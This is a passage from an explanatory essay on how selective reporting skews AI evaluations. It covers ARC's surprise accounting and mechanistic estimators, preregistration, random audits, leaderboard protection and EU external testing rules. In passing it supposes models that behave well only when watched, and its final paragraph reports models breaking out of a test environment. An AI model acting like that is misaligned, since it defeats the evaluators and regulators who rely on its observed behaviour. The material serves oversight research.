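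ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) attributes this to the difficulty of proving that structure is absent. It is easy to guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random, but far harder to prove it. ARC therefore prefers explanations that assume no structure until someone points it out. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote an explanation of this kind for the same networks, approximating the errors instead of bounding them. His estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees were.

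This gives up the protection that proofs provide. ARC describes an image network in which a neuron that detects curves activates a similar neuron in a later layer. Researchers normally assume that no "anti-curve detector" cancels the effect, because nobody has pointed one out. If a reporter knows of one and doesn't mention it, the estimate is wrong in the same way as the one from nine high digits.

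### Surprise accounting

ARC proposes scoring such explanations by "surprise accounting":

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both parts are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss. The first part counts the things in the explanation that worked out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the observed behaviour still is given the explanation.

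ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each process the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit uses AND gates (true if both inputs are true), OR gates (true if at least one is) and NOT gates (which reverse an input). The wiring looks random, but the output is true for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
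| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves are related | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss. An OR gate with random inputs is true three quarters of the time, so knowing about the final gate reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits. The pattern of NOT gates covers 15 pairs of connections, so it takes 15 more bits to state. It implies that the two halves disagree slightly more often than they agree, which raises the chance of a true output to 78.1 percent. The last pattern, which covers seven pairs of gates, shows that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of them is always true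 and no surprise remains.

An explanation that only lists results gets no credit. Listing one of the circuit's outputs adds one bit to the explanation and removes one bit of surprise, so the total stays at 256 bits however many outputs someone lists.

A selective list does even worse. Suppose that exactly half of the 10,000 terms of 0.01 or −0.01 in the earlier sum are positive, so the true total is 0. Without any explanation, the chance of that total is about 0.8 percent, a surprise of 7 bits. Listing the 5,000 positive terms takes at least 5,000 bits. It also makes the true total much less likely, because every unlisted term would have to be negative, which adds another 5,000 bits. The list therefore raises the total surprise from 7 bits to at least 10,000.

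But calculating the second 5,000 bits requires the true total, which is the quantity being estimated. A reader who doesn't know the total sees only that the explanation is long, and an honest explanation of a large network might be long too. Christiano and colleagues accept that surprise accounting would not stop a cherry-picked argument from skewing an estimate. They expect it to help find good arguments, because it favours a short argument that explains a quantity over a long one that calculates it piece by piece.

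Even in that role, the score can mislead someone who judges observations one at a time. In the circuit, the full explanation needs the pattern of AND and OR gates. But without the pattern of NOT gates, that pattern would use 7 bits and remove no surprise, so a search that kept only immediate improvements would discard it.

The score may still help reveal that an explanation is incomplete. ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. Whoever built the circuit had to fix 23 yes-or-no choices, or 23 bits, to make the bottom half the opposite of the top half and join them with an OR gate. An explanation with a total surprise of 107 bits is therefore probably incomplete. For a neural network, this comparison requires knowing how strongly training selected for the behaviour, which is one reason ARC wants to build the explanation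 while the network is training.

### Estimators that can't predict their own errors

Christiano and colleagues also looked for a mathematical property that would make estimates more trustworthy. They proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version of this idea, "iterated estimation", requires

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever the arguments in Π′ are also in Π. In other words, an estimator that has seen only Π′ should expect its estimate to stay the same, on average, when it sees the rest. In the twenty-digit example, the estimate after the first digit is 90.5. The estimator doesn't yet know the digit for √102, so its best guess of its next estimate is also 90.5.

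This property covers arguments that someone names in advance, such as "the digit for √102", because an estimator that expected such an argument to push its estimate upward would already have raised it. The property doesn't cover an argument that someone picks after seeing what it contains, so it doesn't rule out a one-sided reporter.

Suppose a reporter looks at the digits for √101 and √102 and reports the larger. Learning either digit alone would leave the estimate at 90 on average. But the larger of two random digits averages 6.15, so the estimate rises to 6.15 + 19 × 4.5 = 91.65 on average, while the true sum averages 90. The estimator satisfies iterated estimation but is still too high by 1.65 on average. Correcting this error would require information about how the reporter chose.

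An estimator could also satisfy the property by cheating, for instance by recognising any question about its own future estimate and repeating its current one. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried requiring an average error of zero over a specified set of problems. This was hard to compute even in simple cases, and the choice of problems seemed arbitrary. They did not find a formal property they considered satisfactory.

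### Estimating without extrapolating

More recent work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concerns "mechanistic" estimators. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but an ARC researcher gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

In the earlier example of +1s and −1s over 2³⁰ numbers, suppose a reporter supplies 2²⁰ (about a million) selected +1s. The sample average would be 1, but a mechanistic estimate would rise only to 2²⁰/2³⁰, or about 0.001. Even supplying every +1 could raise the mechanistic estimate only to about 0.5.

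As before, the drawback is that honestly chosen samples barely change the estimate. If the true average were 0.5, a million random values would raise the estimate only to about 0.0005, unless the estimator also had an explanation of why the values are mostly positive.

ARC argues that such an explanation should always exist, because a striking pattern in a calculation is unlikely to be a coincidence. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns this into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as random sampling when given a suitable explanation, which can be about as long as the network itself. For a chosen tolerance ε, the estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error must be no more than ε² times the variance of the network's output. If ε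 is 0.01, the estimator has to match a random sample of 10,000 runs.

The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC closed it by requiring one explanation to work for many questions about the network. If c is a randomly chosen question, the requirement becomes

average over c of (estimate − true answer)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance

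Stating one answer no longer helps. But the guarantee holds only on average over random questions, so it doesn't cover a question an opponent chose because the estimator gets it wrong.

ARC has met this standard for some untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* presents a method that passes averages, covariances and more complicated statistics from one layer to the next. The researchers proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, the method can reach a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the target error is small enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greater for rarer events.

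Untrained networks have no learned structure to explain, and neither do the other problems ARC solves in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for untrained networks to the "base case" of a proof by induction, with trained networks still to be addressed.

ARC's rule against extrapolation covers the network, but ARC allows ordinary sampling for facts about the outside world, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. The researcher's reason is that training has heavily optimised the network to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world in that way.

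### What a short explanation can still do

A reporter can barely move a mechanistic estimate by listing individual results, but can move it a long way by describing structure. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two parts, one that always contributes +1 and one that always contributes −1. The output is always 0, and so is the default estimate. A short, true explanation of the first part alone would raise the estimate to 1 for every input.

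Test runs would quickly expose that omission, since they would all give 0. They help less with rare events, which are ARC's main reason for wanting these estimators. In an example from ARC, a network causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each has a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this can estimate that chance with about 3 million runs, while direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸.

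The calculation is accurate only if it includes every connection between the conditions. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times the calculated 10⁻¹⁸. A few million runs would probably reveal a link that strong. But if a weaker link raised the risk to 10⁻¹², a millionfold increase, those runs would be very unlikely to produce a catastrophe.

ARC doesn't require the estimator to check the explanation. In the version of the principle intended for practical use, a second program monitors the network's training and writes the explanation, so its source is known. Some useful facts would be hard to verify. For example, if training tried many random networks and kept an unusual one, the second program could report this but couldn't give a short proof of it. ARC estimates that requiring verifiable explanations would multiply the estimator's running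 time by the number of parameters, which could be a trillion for a large model.

The developer controls the selection rule by deciding in advance how the explanation is produced. This offers little protection to an outsider who receives an explanation from a company with a stake in the result. It is also expensive. If writing the explanation takes as long as training, the total cost doubles, though ARC considers that a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

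An outsider who has the finished network may not be able to write a better explanation. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, mechanistic analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording structure as it forms during training, but this requires access to the training run.

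### Objections to the programme

One former ARC researcher doubts that whole networks can be explained. Some of what a language model does has no deeper explanation inside the model. For example, it completes "Barack" with "Obama" because those words often appear together in its training data. But if researchers can accept that as a brute fact in an explanation, they might also accept "the model behaves well when asked" as one, and fail to notice a model that behaves well only because people are watching.

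The same critic points out that a program with a limited budget has to choose what to explain first. It might use up its budget working out why both apples and the Moon obey gravity, even if the model never connected the two, before reaching the part that matters for safety. The explanation could then be entirely true and still leave out the dangerous part, so selection could happen without a hostile reporter.

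ARC has since changed its position and now wants one explanation of everything the network has learned, roughly as long as the network itself. The estimator would use its own computing time to handle unimportant details. ARC would accept brute facts only about the outside world, and would prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so that preference should rule it out. This reasonably answers the objection about brute facts, but it makes the central task harder because ARC now has to explain all of a trained network's structure.

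Another critic, who spent about three months at ARC, first thought that its attempt to combine proof and statistics in one formal system confused two separate subjects. He later partly changed his mind, reasoning that if every surprising property of a program has a reason, some reasons will be theorems and others statistical, so a theory of reasons would have to include both. He still expects the most ambitious versions of this principle to fail, because some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a program's behaviour.

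In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes two bets. The first, which he considers very likely to be true, is that all computational behaviour has a good explanation. The second, which he considers less likely than not, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

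## Which rules for testing and reporting limit selection?

Proofs and mechanistic estimates don't yet work for large trained models, so people have to limit selection with rules about who chooses the tests, when they choose them and which results they publish.

### Fixing the specification in advance

A provider that picks a ranking criterion after seeing the results can often find one that favours the result it wants. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having researchers publish a dated plan before getting results. For explanations of loan decisions, the plan would name the models, the explanation methods, the random seeds, the ranking criterion and a rule for breaking ties. Hinns and colleagues also recommend stating the computing budget as a number of search steps instead of a time limit, since a faster computer can complete more steps in the same time.

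Medicine adopted preregistration earlier than most fields. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of them registered in advance, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all registered in advance, only 2 did. Twelve of those 25 found benefits on some other measure of heart health, so nearly half might have reported a success if the researchers could have chosen the main outcome after seeing the results. However, approvals of new heart drugs had also been falling since about 1998, so the later treatments may have been less effective.

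The evidence from other fields is mixed. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, and found that the preregistered studies were no less likely to report positive results. They also cite an earlier comparison in which 44 percent of registered reports had positive results, compared with 96 percent of ordinary papers. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before anyone collects data.

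One reason for the difference may be how much the plan specifies. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from economics experiments. It found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking (trying different analyses until one is significant), but registration with a full analysis plan did appear to reduce it. Someone also has to compare the paper with the plan. In sports science, according to *The Uptake of Preregistration*, more than two thirds of preregistered studies contained a hypothesis missing from the registration.

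### Preregistration in AI research

An experiment on a language model may take seconds and cost a few cents, so researchers can run it first and register it later more easily than they could with a medical trial, which takes years. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, a tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have reported either conclusion, and could even have found three models that agreed on it.

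A researcher can try hundreds of combinations of prompts and models, then preregister the one that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore asks researchers to list what they tried before registering. A dishonest researcher can still hide earlier attempts, but would now have to lie rather than just omit them, and someone might discover the lie from logs or colleagues. Preregistration also takes planning, and can commit researchers to an analysis they later realise is poor.

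Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register their whole procedure, along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model that a company releases. Researchers can't test the procedure on that model in advance because it hasn't been released when they register.

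The researchers tested this on two tasks with no real effect. In one, models judged whether AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which day in each of 100 pairs of food diaries had fewer calories. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a result as a "hack" if it exceeded the true value by at least 3 percentage points. The hack failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

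For the diaries, hacks made up 24 percent of all valid results and 27 percent of results that followed a hack on the previous model. Choosing a combination because it had produced a hack once gave almost no advantage. For the reviews, the figures were 12 and 26 percent, so some prompts seem to push several models in the same direction.

A researcher who chose the combination strategically would still have failed at least 60 percent of the time. One drawback is the wait for a new model, which averaged about two weeks. A larger one is that this protocol only suits research in which one model can substitute for another. Someone who wants to know the error rate of a model already in use can't learn it by testing the model's successor, but could register a plan and then collect new test questions.

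Some AI researchers already preregister their evaluations. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), on how language models describe themselves, fixed 13 claims before scoring any predictions on its test data, and nine held exactly as stated. Every claim in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) became "descriptive only" after a recorded deviation from its plan, as the plan required for any such deviation.

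*IatroBench* (2026), which measures what language models leave out of medical answers, includes a table of its departures from the plan. One departure affected a result. The plan excluded empty responses, but the published analysis gave GPT-5.2's empty responses an omission score of 4, well above the cutoff of 0.5. Under the original plan, only five of the six models would have had a significant result on the test for harmful omissions, with GPT-5.2 narrowly missing. Because the paper reports both versions, readers can judge whether the change was sensible.

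A plan also needs a trustworthy date. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its specification in Git, a version-control system, so that later changes would be visible. But Git's history can be rewritten, so readers need a copy or timestamp that the researchers don't control.

### Random audits

An auditor can check whether a provider followed its stated plan by rerunning a sample of cases. In the experiment with ten seeds described earlier, cherry-picking was visible in 8 of the first 100 cases. If selection shows in a share p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.08 and n = 10, that is 0.92¹⁰, or 43 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such case, the auditor needs

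n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is 36 cases when p is 8 percent.

| Share of cases that reveal selection | Chance that 10 cases miss it | Cases needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 8% | 43% | 36 |
| 4% | 66% | 74 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

The 8 percent is an estimate from 100 cases. The true rate could plausibly be 4 percent, so a careful auditor would check about 74 cases.

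The auditor should choose the cases at random, after the provider has submitted its explanations for all of them. A provider that knows which cases the auditor will check can be honest in those and selective in the rest. With ten seeds per explanation, 36 cases take 360 runs, which require little compute for a loan model but may require a lot for a large language model.

Auditing more cases doesn't help if the provider left the unwanted methods or seeds out of its stated specification, because every audited case will then pass.

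### Correcting for many tests

A researcher who runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. A result then counts as significant only if its p-value is 0.25 percent or less, and the chance of any false alarm falls to 1 − 0.9975²⁰ = 4.9 percent.

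The stricter limit also makes real effects harder to detect. An effect that a single test would detect 80 percent of the time would pass the corrected test only about 41 percent of the time. The plan for *IatroBench* specified the Holm–Bonferroni version, which misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 5 percent divided by 20, the next smallest with 5 percent divided by 19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit.

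Both methods require an accurate count of the tests run. If a researcher runs 20 tests but reports only the best five, a reader would set the limit at 1 percent for each. The chance of a false alarm across all 20 tests is then 18 percent, and the reader couldn't tell this from the paper.

### Protecting a test set

A hidden test set loses its value if people can keep submitting models and seeing their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on leaderboards that requires no knowledge of the task. Suppose every question has two possible answers. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 submissions, the combined entry would score about 57 percent by a rough calculation, but it would still get 50 percent on new questions.

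Their algorithm, the Ladder, limits what an entrant can learn from each score:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as 1 percentage point.
2. For each submission, the algorithm calculates the error rate on the hidden answers.
3. If this is lower than the best error rate displayed so far by more than η, the algorithm rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and displays it as the new best. The first submission always sets a score.
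4. Otherwise it displays the old best again.

Suppose the step is 1 point and the displayed error rate is 20 percent. A submission with an error rate of 19.4 percent leaves the display unchanged, while one with 18.3 percent changes it to 18. The display can change only about 100 times, however many submissions someone makes, so submitters learn little from it about the hidden answers.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the displayed score stays close to the true error rate of the best submission so far. For k submissions and n hidden answers, the gap is at most on the order of

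(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions, k, appears only inside a logarithm, so it has little effect on the possible error. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, used a method at the time whose possible error grew with √k.

The guarantee covers only the best score so far, so an entrant whose submission doesn't clearly improve on it never learns how good that submission was. It also doesn't ensure that the test questions represent real use. Picking the best of many submissions still causes some error, and Blum and Hardt show that no method can always keep this error below the order of √(log k / n), even if entrants choose all their submissions in advance.

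Entrants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Organisers can run one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard, instead of one for each team, so that they don't rely on honest accounts.

The reusable holdout, from Dwork and colleagues' *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), applies a similar idea to data analysis in general. The analyst has a training set and can query a hidden holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each query, such as how often a model is right, the algorithm compares the answers from the two sets. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added. Otherwise, it returns the training answer,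 which tells the analyst almost nothing new about the holdout set. After it has returned a fixed number of holdout answers, it stops responding to queries.

In 2015, Kaggle mainly limited how often teams could submit, and it used a separate set of hidden answers for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from one of its competitions with the Ladder and got almost the same ranking, probably because there had been little overfitting to prevent. It is unclear how many leaderboards use either method today. Arena's 2026 policy relies on new votes to correct inflated scores, but still gives companies private results for each version, the kind of feedback the Ladder withholds.

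### Publishing every run

Publishing all results, including failures, would let readers see what a developer might otherwise leave out. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) offers a checklist for preregistered evaluations that includes a record of costs covering excluded and aborted runs. Such a record could be hard to fake if it has to match the bills from the company that hosts the model. A developer might still call an unwanted run a pilot or a software test and leave it out.

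Current reporting falls far short of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Results for 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark each came from a single party, so readers usually had nothing to compare them with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, about half the cases showed differences larger than the study's 5 percent threshold.

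These figures describe missing information and don't show that anyone chose results to mislead.

Requiring people to register tests doesn't guarantee that they will publish the results. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* looked at completed clinical trials in the US registry that started in 2007, the year the registry launched its results database, and found that 36 percent had posted results. The registry at least shows that the other trials exist, while a private test of an AI model may have no public record.

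### Why reproducing a result isn't enough

Suppose a developer runs a program with 100 random seeds and publishes the best result, which came from seed 73, along with the code. Anyone who runs the code with seed 73 will get the same result. They would also get it if the developer had tried only seed 73, so the match gives no information about the other 99 runs.

Running the program with new seeds is more useful, because the new scores will tend to be lower if the published score was mostly luck. But new runs can't reveal a bad result on a benchmark the developer never mentioned.

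### Tests chosen by outsiders

An outside evaluator who chooses the benchmarks, questions and settings removes most of the developer's opportunities for selection, but the developer can still influence the result through the access it gives. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. A developer could also commission several evaluations and publish only the most favourable, unless the evaluators have the right to publish their own findings. Outside evaluators can also prefer certain results, so they too should fix their plans in advance.

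The European Union's voluntary code of practice addresses some of this. Its safety chapter is for companies with the most advanced general-purpose models, which can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess these models. A company is exempt if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The code calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what that means in practice.

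The code, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. It also requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the evaluations they conduct under the safety chapter, including the results, for at least ten years after release, and to give them to the EU's AI Office on request. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The AI Office could therefore discover that a summary left out a bad result, but an outside reader could not. Tests that a company runs for other purposes, such as marketing, may not be in these records.

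The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It is too early to say whether these powers have changed what companies report.

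Regulators sometimes still have to rely on what companies choose to disclose. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations. They may know about tests that don't appear in any document the AI Office could request.
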